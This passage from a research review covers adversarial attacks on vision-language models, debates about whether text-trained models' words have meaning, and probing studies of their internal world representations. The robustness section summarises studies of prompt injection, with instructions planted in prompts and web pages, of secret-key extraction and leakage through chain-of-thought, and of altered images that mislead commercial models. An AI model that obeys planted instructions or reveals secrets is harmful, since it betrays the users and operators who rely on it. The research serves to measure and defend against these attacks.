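| AdvXL-G | Web images with text, then ImageNet | 45.8 | 22.4 |
| AdvXLCLIP-L | Web images with text | 51.9 | 25.9 |

AdvXLCLIP-L is the same size as the CLIP encoder in the first row and smaller than AdvXL-G, yet it outperformed AdvXL-G both with and without an attack. A larger encoder with the same kind of training as AdvXLCLIP-L was only slightly more robust. Malik and colleagues conclude that large-scale adversarial training on images paired with text is the critical factor. They have good evidence that size is not the critical factor, but their evidence for the role of text is weaker. The encoder trained only on ImageNet had far fewer training images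 and no captions, so either difference could explain its poor result.

The order of training also mattered. When Malik and colleagues adversarially trained a LLaVA model with the ordinary CLIP encoder, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 54.5% to 36.5%, and accuracy under the strongest attack stayed at zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L as the encoder, the same training raised accuracy under attack from 25.9% to 30.2%. None of these improvements needed a new architecture, which is evidence against the idea that robustness requires a component these models lack. But even the best version lost well over a third of its accuracy under attack.

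### Longer reasoning about text

Unlike adversarial training, longer reasoning needs no advance knowledge of the attack. Zaremba and colleagues tested OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, on arithmetic and other mathematical problems. The attacker controlled part of each prompt, and the model was instructed to ignore that part. The attacker tried to make the model answer 42, the right answer plus one, or seven times the right answer.

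For a given amount of effort by the attacker, the attack success rate generally fell towards zero as the models reasoned for longer, even though they had no adversarial training on these tasks. At very low levels of reasoning, a little more sometimes made an attack more successful, probably because the model needs some computation to do what the attacker wants. If the attacker wants the right answer multiplied by seven, for example, the model must first find the right answer. In another test, the researchers planted instructions in a web page that the model had to consult, and more reasoning cut the success rate to zero in most settings.

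Zaremba and colleagues also found that more reasoning didn't reliably help where it was unclear what the rules required. Attackers who could directly alter the vectors inside the model still often succeeded. One prompt led o1-mini to reason less, which brought back much of its vulnerability, though o1-preview resisted the prompt better.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) extended the test to 12 open reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, varying the reasoning allowance from 100 to 16,000 tokens. In one task, the model had to ignore an instruction contained in a document. With the larger allowance, QwQ-32B did so about 75% of the time, up from 35%. In another task, the model had to keep a secret key from a user who tried to extract it, and its success rate rose from about 60% to 80%.

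The benefit reversed when Wu and colleagues looked at the reasoning itself instead of the final answer. They counted a failure whenever the secret or the forbidden content appeared anywhere in the chain of thought. By this measure, another model's robustness to planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% as the allowance grew. Their explanation resembles LeCun's argument about accumulating errors. If every token has at least a probability p of revealing something it shouldn't, then for a chain of L tokens

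P(at least one leak) ≥ 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ

If p is 1 in 10,000, the bound is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Later correction can still fix the final answer, but it can't undo the leak of a secret that an attacker has already read.

How much this matters depends on what the attacker wants. If only the model's answer has any effect, a model that repeats a planted instruction while deciding to ignore it has done little harm. But leaking a key is a real failure, and so is taking an action through a tool while still reasoning. Wu and colleagues point out that hiding the chain of thought from users does not prevent such actions.

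### Longer reasoning about images

More reasoning helps much less against altered images. Zaremba and colleagues tested a version of o1 that accepts images, using 200 photographs that other researchers had altered to mislead Google's Bard. *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of reasoning shown. Some of that drop may reflect better image recognition in general, since more reasoning also raised accuracy on the unaltered photographs.

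McDonald and colleagues propose that longer reasoning helps more if the parts of an attacked input are already familiar to the model from training. They ran several open models on the same 200 photographs, with and without a chain of thought. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after adding it.

| Model | Adversarial training | Unaltered images | Altered images |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | No | 69.5 → 82.0 | 38.0 → 44.5 |
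| FARE-LLaVA-1.5 | Light | 61.5 → 71.0 | 56.0 → 65.5 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-1.5 | Extensive | 62.0 → 72.5 | 62.0 → 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | No | 57.0 → 67.5 | 13.0 → 18.0 |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | No | 63.5 → 68.5 | 27.0 → 27.5 |

The LLaVA models chose among 30 answers and the two larger models among 1,000, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Still, models with 72 and 90 billion parameters lost more than half their accuracy on images altered to fool a different system.

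McDonald and colleagues find that chain-of-thought reasoning significantly improves accuracy on altered images only in the two models with adversarial training. This result depends partly on their strict threshold of p < 0.01, since LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen would also count as having improved at the more common threshold of 0.05. LLaVA-1.5's accuracy on altered images is 55% of its accuracy on unaltered ones without a chain of thought and 54% with one. For FARE-LLaVA, which was adversarially trained, the figures are 91% and 92%. In these models, reasoning seems to have improved recognition in general, while adversarial training determined what share of their accuracy they kept under attack.

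Two further experiments fit their proposal better. In one, they put a correct description of an object in the prompt and told the model to trust it over the image. Without the description, an attacker needed an average of 6.2 search steps against LLaVA-1.5 and 25.4 against Delta2-LLaVA. When the description was repeated five times, the averages rose to 7.4 and 63.2. In the other experiment, they retrained only the vision encoder of InternVL 3.5, a reasoning model with about 20 billion parameters. Reasoning for thousands of tokens significantly improved the retrained model's performance on altered images, but had not done so before retraining. Given an altered photograph of a weevil, the retrained model mentioned the insect's characteristic snout 28 times. The original model mentioned the snout four times, described it as absent and gave a wrong answer.

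### Altered images and the models of 2026

Attackers usually can't see inside commercial models, so they compute image changes on open vision encoders and hope the changes also work on the commercial models. Yuan, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*, tested 15 models this way on 1,000 pairs of pictures. They changed each pixel value in one picture by at most 16/255, about 6% of the brightness range, to make a model describe the other picture, the target, instead. GPT-4o compared the model's description of the altered picture with its description of the target and rated their similarity from 0 to 1.

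Under the usual rule, an attack succeeds if the similarity exceeds 0.5. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeed under this rule and three others.

| Model | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 76.8 | 58.5 | 12.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.3 | 46.9 | 33.6 | 3.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 44.5 | 26.8 | 3.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9 | 67.4 | 45.5 | 5.2 |
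| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4 | 50.8 | 32.5 | 4.0 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 95.6 | 80.6 | 67.0 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 94.8 | 77.6 | 60.1 | 11.7 |

Depending on the threshold, the reported success rate of the same attack on Claude could be 94% or 12%. The instructions to GPT-4o reserve scores from 0.3 to 0.5 for descriptions that are related but not very similar, so the most lenient threshold counts some doubtful cases. A score above 0.9 requires nearly the same description, which is more than most attackers would need. The middle columns are the most informative, but they still count an attack as failed when the model wrongly describes something that is in neither picture.

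The judge can also count failed attacks as successes. At the 0.5 threshold, four older attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time against 11 of the models, but 9% to 16% of the time against Gemma 3 27B. Gemma's descriptions may be general enough to match many pictures.

Switching on reasoning barely changed the success rate at the 0.5 threshold, which went from 44.5% to 46.1% for GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 50.8% to 51.0% for Gemini 3 Flash. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the attack corrupts what the model perceives before reasoning begins. This would explain why longer reasoning helps against misleading text, which the model can still read correctly, but not against altered images.

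Attacks succeed much more often when larger changes are permitted. Across three commercial models, Yuan and colleagues measured average success rates of 4% at a bound of 4/255, 28% at 8/255, 60% at 16/255 and 80% at 32/255. The low rate at 4/255 reflects the attacker's lack of access as much as the models' robustness. With full access to the ordinary LLaVA model, Malik and colleagues could make it produce a caption of their choice almost every time at the same bound.

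### From one generation to the next

In August 2026, Jia, Qin and colleagues tested a stronger attack on GPT-5.6 Luna, Sol and Terra, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash (*Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*). It succeeded 66.7% of the time on average, with a bound of 16/255 and a required similarity of at least 0.5. They tested older models on the same 1,000 pairs of pictures, so the generations can be compared. The table gives success rates in per cent for this attack and for MPCAttack, the strongest earlier attack on average.

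| Model | MPCAttack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.3 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 31.5 | 61.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.4 | 82.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.3 | 77.6 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3 | 81.2 |

The newer OpenAI and Anthropic models resisted both attacks better than their predecessors, while the newer Gemini model did slightly worse. However, the new attack worked more often on GPT-5.6 Sol than MPCAttack had on GPT-5.5, so better attacks outweighed OpenAI's improvement. In the earlier study by Yuan and colleagues, Gemini 3 Flash was more robust than Gemini 2.5 Flash under all four scoring rules, but whether GPT-5.4 was more robust than GPT-5.2 depended on the rule.

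These comparisons can't show what caused the changes, because the companies don't disclose whether they used adversarial training or a different vision encoder. Size alone appears to have little effect on robustness. Jia and colleagues' attacks succeeded 82.1% of the time against the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL and 82.3% against the 72-billion-parameter version. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was only a little more robust than the 8-billion-parameter version.

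Cleaning up images before the model processes them helps somewhat. Jia and colleagues tried six methods, including compression and filters, on 100 pairs of images, and the attacks' average success rate against six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 68.8%. Malik and colleagues got much larger gains by adding random noise to the images given to LLaVA, even when the attacker knew that the defence used noise. But the gains did not extend to an attacker with full access who adapted the attack to the whole defence.

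### What would settle the point

A decisive test would train vision-language models of several sizes on the same data, with and without adversarial training at each size. Independent attackers with full access to the models would try to mislead them, adapting to any defence and using increasing amounts of compute. The testers would report how much compute the attackers needed to reach a fixed success rate, not just the success rate at a single amount of compute.

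If the compute needed for an attack grew faster than the compute needed to train a larger model to resist it, scaling up would eventually protect the defender. If it grew more slowly at every model size, the attacker would keep the advantage, and developers would need a different training method or architecture. Testing each vision encoder with different lengths of reasoning would show whether longer reasoning protects against adversarial images or just improves accuracy on all images.

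The success rates assume that people still see the original scene in the altered pictures. To check this, people would have to describe the same pictures without a time limit. The testers should also publish results for a range of similarity thresholds, and the scores for unaltered pictures and for two separate descriptions of the same picture. Those scores would show how often the judge finds a match by chance and how high a complete success is likely to score.

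## Whether words can have meaning for a system trained on text

A model that misidentifies an altered photograph of a weevil has made a measurable mistake. Whether its word "weevil" refers to weevils is a separate question, and philosophers argued about versions of it decades before language models existed. Some hold that no amount of text could give a machine's words meaning. If they are right, neither more text nor a new architecture that still learns only from text will help, so this dispute only partly overlaps with the one about scaling. Van Duijn and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which about half of language-processing researchers agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language in some non-trivial sense.

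### The room and the dictionary

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle argued that running a program is not enough for understanding. He imagined sitting in a room and receiving questions in Chinese, which he can't read. He follows rules about the shapes of the characters to produce answers that pass for those of a native speaker. He does everything a computer running the program would do but understands no Chinese, so Searle concluded that the computer wouldn't understand any either.

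A common reply is that the whole system of Searle, the rules and the notes might understand Chinese even if Searle doesn't. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still not understand a word. But this assumes that any understanding the rules produced would have to be his own.

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, made a similar point with a dictionary. Someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese would find that every definition led to more characters they couldn't read. Harnad thinks this would be difficult for someone learning Chinese as a second language. Scholars have deciphered ancient languages in a similar way, but they already knew another language and a good deal about the world. He thinks someone learning Chinese as a first language this way would never learn what the characters mean, and that a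 machine with only symbols is in much the same position.

Defenders of symbolic AI answered that they only had to connect the symbols to the world in the right way. Harnad replied that this connection is most of the problem, and he proposed building it from perception. A system would start with copies of what reaches its senses, such as the shapes that horses project onto a retina. By comparing these copies, it could tell two horses apart, but it could not recognise both as horses, because their shapes blend into those of mules and donkeys. To recognise horses, the system would have to learn which features separate them from everything it might confuse with them. It would then apply the name "horse" to whatever has those features.

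A new name can gain such a connection if it is defined using names that already have one. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes could identify a zebra at first sight after hearing that a zebra is a horse with stripes.

Harnad suggested that a neural network could learn the distinguishing features. He didn't think a network would be enough on its own, because the networks of the time didn't combine names into sentences by rule. He therefore proposed a hybrid, but without a separate symbolic module, since each basic symbol depends on the perceptual features behind it. To pass his test, the system would have to meet a formal definition of a symbol system and be able to discriminate, identify and describe everything its symbols refer to. Harnad conceded that passing would not guarantee that the system had captured subjective meaning.

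He was writing about symbolic programs. Language models work with vectors instead of symbols, but *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that a similar problem arises for those trained only on text.

### Harnad's verdict on language models

Thirty-five years later, Harnad (2025), in *Language writ large*, applied the argument to GPT-4 in a conversation with the model. He and his co-workers had treated a dictionary as a graph, with an arrow from each defining word to each word it helps to define. They found that the smallest set of words from which a reader could learn all the others has about 1,000 words, though many different sets of that size will do. This is the smallest set whose removal leaves no circular chain of definitions. Harnad warns against assuming that a child learns a language this way, and expects people to learn far more words than the minimum through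 direct experience.

In Harnad's view, GPT-4 has not connected even one word to the world, so it can't learn what other words mean from definitions. He compares it to a dictionary, whose words get their meaning from the people who wrote it. GPT-4 can still explain a new word to users, because they know what the words in the explanation refer to. Harnad limits the problem to words that refer to things, and accepts that text is enough for learning to use words such as "if", which have no referents.

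On this account, GPT-4 lacks the ability to perceive and handle things. Harnad adds that Searle's argument would not work against a robot with that ability, because a person can carry out a computation by hand but can't stand in for the robot's senses.

He still has to explain why a model without grounding does so well, and he offers some hunches. One is that the overall pattern of what people say and don't say resembles the world in ways that show up only across an enormous amount of text. If so, text contains a good deal of information about how the world is arranged. Several of his opponents start from the same idea.

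### The octopus

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made the best-known argument about language models in particular. They take meaning to be a relation

M ⊆ E × I

where E is the set of expressions in a language and I is the set of communicative intents, the things people use expressions to get across. M contains every pair of an expression and an intent that it can convey. To understand an expression is to recover the intent behind it. Intents concern something outside language, such as a window that the speaker wants open, and training text contains the expressions without the intents. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only to predict text cannot learn M, however much text it gets.

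They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus that can't see the islands taps the cable and learns to predict the replies. Then it cuts the cable and impersonates one islander. It manages small talk, but when the other islander sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it can only reply with vague praise, because it doesn't know what "coconut" and "rope" refer to. When she asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, it can't help her.

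The conclusion doesn't follow from the two premises alone. Even if text leaves out the intents, a learner might infer them from it, much as astronomers infer what stars are made of without visiting one. Bender and Koller say that text carries too little information for this, but the story only illustrates that claim and doesn't prove it.

A stronger argument is that text might reveal how everything is related to everything else without revealing which thing is which. An unlabelled street map poses the same problem. Someone walking round the city can work out which line is which street if the streets are irregular enough, but not if they form a perfect grid. Someone who never sees the city can't match the lines to the streets in either case.

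Bender and Koller also limit their argument to systems trained purely to predict text, and they accept that other data could supply some meaning. In another of their examples, a model trains on a large collection of Java programs but has no way of learning what the programs do when they run. Colleagues pointed out that such collections include tests that pair a program's inputs with the right outputs. Bender and Koller conceded that a learner able to interpret these tests would have partial grounding. Developers now reward models for code that passes tests when it runs, which provides much more evidence of this kind. By Bender and Koller's standard, models trained this way have more than text to learn from, at least about code, and this training required no change of architecture.

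The story of the bear also implies a prediction about performance. When Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, a 2019 model, the question, it replied, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give practical advice. Bender and Koller also argued that a system without meaning would have to memorise endless replies, because people keep having new things to say. That argument is hard to reconcile with AI systems' proofs of open mathematical problems, though those systems' training included more than text prediction.

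Neither success refutes the claim about meaning, because Bender and Koller can still say that the reader supplies the meaning, as the islander does when she takes the octopus's praise for a real opinion. But if a system could answer every question well and still count as understanding nothing, its lack of understanding would not predict anything about its answers.

### Meaning as relations between concepts

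Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reject the premise that meaning requires a connection to something outside language. A country could have postage stamps made of clear glass, stamps too small to see, or stamps that people buy and track entirely online. So something is a stamp because of its relation to letters, payment and delivery, regardless of how it looks. A model that has learned how these concepts relate has learned an important part of what "stamp" means. Philosophers call this approach conceptual role theory. Piantadosi and Hill add that anyone who knows the right relations can use them to work out what a word refers to.

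The theory fits words such as "and" best. Someone who knows that "A and B" implies A and implies B, and that A and B together imply "A and B", seems to know everything "and" means. Yet *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that even "and" has no meaning when a model produces it. This claim goes further than Harnad's view that text is enough for learning to use such words.

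Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, object that people's concepts rest on perception, action and the need to justify oneself to other speakers, so a model could copy the relations between concepts without having the same meanings. That may be true, but it describes how people acquire their concepts, and Piantadosi and Hill could reply that it doesn't show which part of the process gives those concepts their meaning.

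### Reference through other speakers

Another reply accepts that words must refer to things but denies that each speaker needs direct contact with those things. People can talk about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano without having met him because they belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to people who did. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) apply this argument to language models. The models learn from what that community has written, so their words may get their reference in much the same way.

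Speakers can refer to something even when they are wrong about it. Many people know Peano only as the discoverer of the axioms of arithmetic that bear his name, although Richard Dedekind had published them earlier. When these people use the name "Peano", they still refer to Peano.

It is hard to decide who belongs to the community. A parrot that repeats "Peano" presumably doesn't refer to Peano. Saul Kripke, who made the causal account of names famous, required that people who pick up a name intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they heard it from. Models fail this condition if they have no intentions, but they may well meet it if using the name consistently in the right contexts is enough.

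*Understanding AI* (2024) applies several philosophical theories of meaning to language models and concludes that the models already understand language in an elementary sense.

### Five senses of grounding

Some of the disagreement arises because people use "grounding" for different things. Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, distinguish five:

- Sensorimotor grounding connects a word to perception and action, as when "grasp" calls up the feeling of closing a hand.
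- Communicative grounding is the shared understanding that two speakers build up in a conversation.
- Epistemic grounding connects statements to a source of knowledge that can support them, such as a database.
- Relational grounding connects words to one another, as "hot" to "cold".
- Referential grounding connects a word, or a state inside a system, to the thing in the world that it is about.

Mollo and Millière think the referential sense is the one that matters. On their account, a state inside a model is about something if it carries information about that thing and has the function of doing so. Training can provide that function. For example, rewarding a model for true answers tends to preserve internal states that track the facts. They also think that training a model to predict text could be enough in limited domains, so its words might refer when it discusses some subjects but not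 others.

On this account, a model needs neither a body nor a new architecture for words to have meaning for it. Much of the philosophical question also becomes a question about the model's training and internal states.

### Meaning at second hand

Floridi and colleagues argue that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it. For a person's question h, let P_human(h) be the set of statements that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources. P_AI(h) is the set of statements that people read into the model's answer. The model succeeds if

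P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

People also have direct experience of the world, which the model lacks. The model works only with material that people have already connected to the world, so Floridi and colleagues credit its successes to the people who produced that material.

Floridi and colleagues conclude that hallucinations (answers containing statements that the human sources don't support) are unavoidable. This doesn't follow from a model's lack of experience. A program that only copies relevant sentences from a reliable encyclopedia has no experience either, yet it doesn't hallucinate in this sense. Floridi and colleagues themselves cite a retrieval system that they say ensures success by checking its output against a knowledge base.

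Their condition doesn't measure truth either. The payment company Klarna's support chatbot correctly answered a programming question, and they count this as a failure because the answer wasn't in the company's documents. Under their condition, repeating a falsehood from the human sources would count as a success.

Adding cameras or robot bodies would not change their view of current systems, because sensors supply digital representations instead of experience. But Harnad would accept a robot that could recognise and deal with things as people do. One could also object that human eyes, too, send the brain only signals.

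Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, see the dependence on human authors as a possible solution. They review evidence that systems trained separately on text, images and sound arrange concepts in similar ways. Their explanation is that words such as "mountain", "trail" and "camping" occur together in text because people encounter those things together, so the pattern in the text is an indirect effect of a pattern in the world. They suggest that this causal link may be enough to give a model's words meaning.

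They also suggest that the octopus, given a camera, could work out what "coconut" refers to without ever having seen one. It could arrange its pictures by similarity and look for the best match between that arrangement and the arrangement of the islanders' words. As in the street-map problem, the arrangements must be irregular enough for the right match to stand out, and there is some evidence that they are. Ramidi and Scharp report that Schnaus and colleagues matched a vision model to a language model without any paired examples. The result sorted CIFAR-10 photographs into their ten classes with 51.1% accuracy, against 10% for guessing.

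Bender and Koller had described a similar system that learns from English text and a separate collection of unlabelled photographs, and they saw no way for it to connect the two. The experiment counts against that claim. But matching ten class names to ten groups of pictures is much easier than matching a whole vocabulary, and a system that also has pictures, unlike the octopus in Bender and Koller's thought experiment, does not learn from text alone.

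The similar arrangements may also have other causes. Ramidi and Scharp point out that the training methods share much of their mathematics, and that people recorded all the data with equipment designed for human senses. Similarity alone also cannot amount to reference. They note that "dragon" has almost the same neighbours in English as its equivalent has in Portuguese, although dragons do not exist.

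Harnad, Floridi and colleagues, and Ramidi and Scharp all accept that the world shapes human experience, that experience shapes text, and that text shapes the model. They disagree about whether meaning acquired this way can belong to the model.

### Which claims an experiment could test

No experiment could settle that disagreement by itself. If one model were trained on human text and another got identical parameters by an extremely unlikely accident, no test of the two models could tell them apart. On a causal account, though, only the trained one refers to anything. If meaning requires experience, that is similarly hard to test for, because a machine might behave exactly as if it had experience without having any.

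Other claims can be tested. Researchers would need a strong model trained without images, human feedback or rewards for working code to test whether a system trained only on text fails where the octopus does, which rules out the leading commercial models. They could test whether the relations in text determine what words refer to by repeating the matching experiment with ever larger vocabularies. Ramidi and Scharp propose using a simulated world, in which researchers know the facts and can generate text, images and sound from them separately. If models trained on each kind of data recovered the same underlying structure, shared recording equipment could not explain the similarity.

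Mollo and Millière's account predicts that some of a model's internal states track things in the world and that training preserved them because they do. Researchers can look for such states and alter them to see whether the model's answers change. According to van Duijn and colleagues, Ellie Pavlick argues that researchers should settle the question by studying representations in this way, not by thought experiments alone. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, she argues that these systems can serve as plausible models of how people understand language.

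Knowing that a model's words refer to things would still tell us little about how well it performs. A model whose word "Paris" refers to Paris could place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, just as a person can refer to Peano and be wrong about him. Conversely, a program might translate accurately without understanding either language, a possibility that Bender and Koller accept as a surprising consequence of their argument. A model's brittleness or robustness therefore does not establish whether its words have meaning.

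Researchers could measure grounding without relying on a model's errors by testing how accurately its internal states track the things it describes. They could then compare topics on which the model answers ordinary questions equally well but tracks the facts more or less accurately. If it made fewer mistakes on reworded questions about the topics it tracked better, that would support the idea that weak grounding causes brittleness.

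## What text-trained models represent about the physical world

Researchers can check how closely a model's internal states track the world by reading its activations while it processes a word. They disagree about whether training on text alone gives a model a usable representation of the physical world that also helps with tasks it was not trained on. Whether such a representation would amount to meaning is a separate question.

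### Reading and editing internal states

The usual tool is a linear probe. Researchers run many inputs, such as the names of cities, through a model and save the vector h that one layer produces for each. They then fit a simple formula,

ŷ = Wh + b

to predict a known fact y, such as a city's latitude. W and b belong to the probe, and the model itself stays unchanged. If the formula also works for cities left out of the fitting, the vectors contain information about location. R² is the share of the variation in y that the probe accounts for, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

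Recovering information from a model with a probe does not show that the model uses it. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) describe how a probe could also supply the geography itself. A model might record only which country a city is in, and the probe could learn a latitude for each country during its own training and still produce a decent map. A network with random weights also preserves some information about its input, so a probe's accuracy needs to be compared with a baseline.

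Researchers test whether the model uses the information by changing h partway through the computation, so that the probe reads a different value, and then letting the model continue. If the output changes as the new value implies, the model relies on that information, at least for that task.

### Colours, places and dates

In the CIELAB colour space, the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look to people. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared this space with the vectors for colour words in BERT and two similar models trained only on text. They ranked all pairs of 18 common colour terms by similarity in each space. When the words appeared in simple sentences, the ranking from BERT's best layer correlated with the CIELAB ranking at 0.24 (Kendall's τ). This means the two rankings agreed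 about 62% of the time on which of two colour pairs was more similar, against 50% by chance.

The match between text and colour vision is modest, and much of it can be found without a large model. A linear probe on BERT's vectors scored 0.76 after subtracting its score on shuffled colours, while simple statistics about which words occur near each colour term scored 0.70 to 0.72. So even simple patterns in text contain some of the structure of colour vision.

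Gurnee and Tegmark probed the Llama 2 models for the locations of places and the dates of people, works and news. The table gives R² on names not used to train the probe.

| What the probe predicts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Places in the United States | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Places in New York City | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Death years of historical figures | 0.785 | 0.835 |
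| Release dates of songs, films and books | 0.788 | 0.885 |
| Dates of news headlines | 0.564 | 0.746 |

The larger model did better throughout, but even its map of New York is poor, probably because few people write about individual schools and bridges. Putting ten random tokens before a place's name made its location much harder to decode. Meaningless text therefore affects the internal map, much as it affects newer models' answers to exam questions.

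Gurnee and Tegmark tested whether the geographic information came from the probe rather than the model. They refitted the probe without any places from one country, tested it on that country, and repeated this for every country. They measured error as the share of other places that the probe put closer to a place's true position than the place itself. For the 70B model, leaving out the country being tested raised this error from 7% to 16%, where guessing would give 50%. The probe got the missing countries' relative positions right but not their absolute ones. Gurnee and Tegmark consider this weak evidence that the model itself represents space.

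They also tested whether the model uses what it represents. When they fixed the activity of one neuron in the 7B model at different values, the model predicted different decades for a song, a film and a book. This is evidence that the model uses the neuron to represent time, but it comes from only three prompts. Representing places and dates also falls short of having a world model, which has to predict what an action will do.

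### The board inside the Othello model

The board game Othello is a small world in which actions have consequences. A player places a disc and flips any opposing discs in a line between it and another of their own, so working out the board from a list of moves takes some computation. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves, written as lists of squares, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board.

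Only 0.01% of the moves Othello-GPT predicted were illegal. Li and colleagues then picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it, and trained another model on the rest. That model still predicted illegal moves only 0.02% of the time, so memory of whole games can't explain its success.

In a model trained on Othello moves, linear probes misread at least 20% of the board's squares. A probe with a hidden layer misread only 1.7%, compared with about 26% when applied to an untrained network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) later found that a linear probe works if it classifies discs as belonging to the current player or the opponent, instead of as black or white. A failed probe may therefore mean only that researchers looked for the information in the wrong form.

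Li and colleagues then edited the internal vectors until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from white to black. Measured against the legal moves on the altered board, the model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors before the edit and 0.12 after it. The edits worked just as well on boards that no legal game can produce, which could not have appeared in training. This is strong evidence that the model uses an internal board to choose its moves. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) repeated the training with seven language models and recovered the board with up to 99% accuracy without labelled examples.

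But Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the moves completely determine the board and a computer can generate as many training games as needed. When Li and colleagues trained on about 112,000 championship games instead of generated ones, 5.17% of the predicted moves were illegal and the best probe misclassified 9.4% of the squares. Text about the physical world is far less complete than a list of moves, since people rarely write down where everything in a room is.

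### Whether text and image models converge

If text conveys the structure of the world, a model trained on text and one trained on pictures should organise things in similar ways. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality.

Like Ramidi and Scharp, they start from things that occur together in the world and therefore also in the data. Some training methods give items a and b vectors whose similarity approximates

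log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

This measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. If pictures and sentences both recorded every event without loss, this quantity and the similarities would be the same for both. But real captions leave out most of what a picture shows. Huh and colleagues acknowledge this, and also note that a picture can hardly express "I believe in the freedom of speech".

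To test the hypothesis, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each one, they listed the ten other pictures that an image model represents as most similar to it, and the ten other captions that a language model represents as most similar to its caption. The score is the average overlap between the two lists, with each caption matched to its picture. Better language models scored higher, but the highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. They left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a real difference.

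In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) found that the score depends heavily on the size of the collection. Among 1,024 pictures, the ten nearest to a photograph of a car may be the only other vehicles. Among millions, an image model finds cars in the same pose, while a language model finds captions about the same make. For one pair of image and language models, the score fell from 0.135 with 1,024 items to 0.008 with 15 million. Pairs of image models and pairs of language models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in similarly enlarged collections, so the size of the collection alone doesn't explain the fall.

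The models still agreed on broad categories. The score stayed stable when Koepke and colleagues compared the nearest 1% of the collection instead of the nearest ten items. Longer captions brought the two kinds of model closer, but only up to about 100 to 250 words. Gains from better language models also levelled off among recent ones on tests of knowledge and reasoning.

Two other re-tests in 2026 corrected the similarity scores for effects such as network size. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) reports that agreement on overall arrangement largely disappeared, while agreement on near neighbours remained. Koepke and colleagues reply that the ten nearest of about a thousand items are still a coarse group. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' representations match fairly well on which items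 are related, both nearby and across the whole collection, but much less on exact distances.

Similarity between models' internal representations may not come from the world. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and found that untrained networks resembled one another more than trained ones did. Some of the similarity must therefore come from the shared architecture. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that some of it may be spurious correlation. Ramidi and Scharp treat the accuracy of any shared structure as a separate question, since two models can share an inaccurate structure.

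### Features tied to sensing and moving

People also know things about objects that they rarely put into words, such as how a cup feels in the hand. Xu and colleagues (2025, *Nature Human Behaviour*) compared language models' judgements of words with people's. According to *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, models reproduce many kinds of human ratings well, but Xu and colleagues found that the models had trouble judging how strongly a word relates to the senses and to movement. Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025), in *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, see such comparisons as a way to distinguish what people learn through language from what they learn through their bodies.

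The gap does not prove that the information is missing from text. In a later study, further training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' judgements of sensorimotor strength. The models may have learned to use information they already had, or they may have picked up regularities in the ratings.

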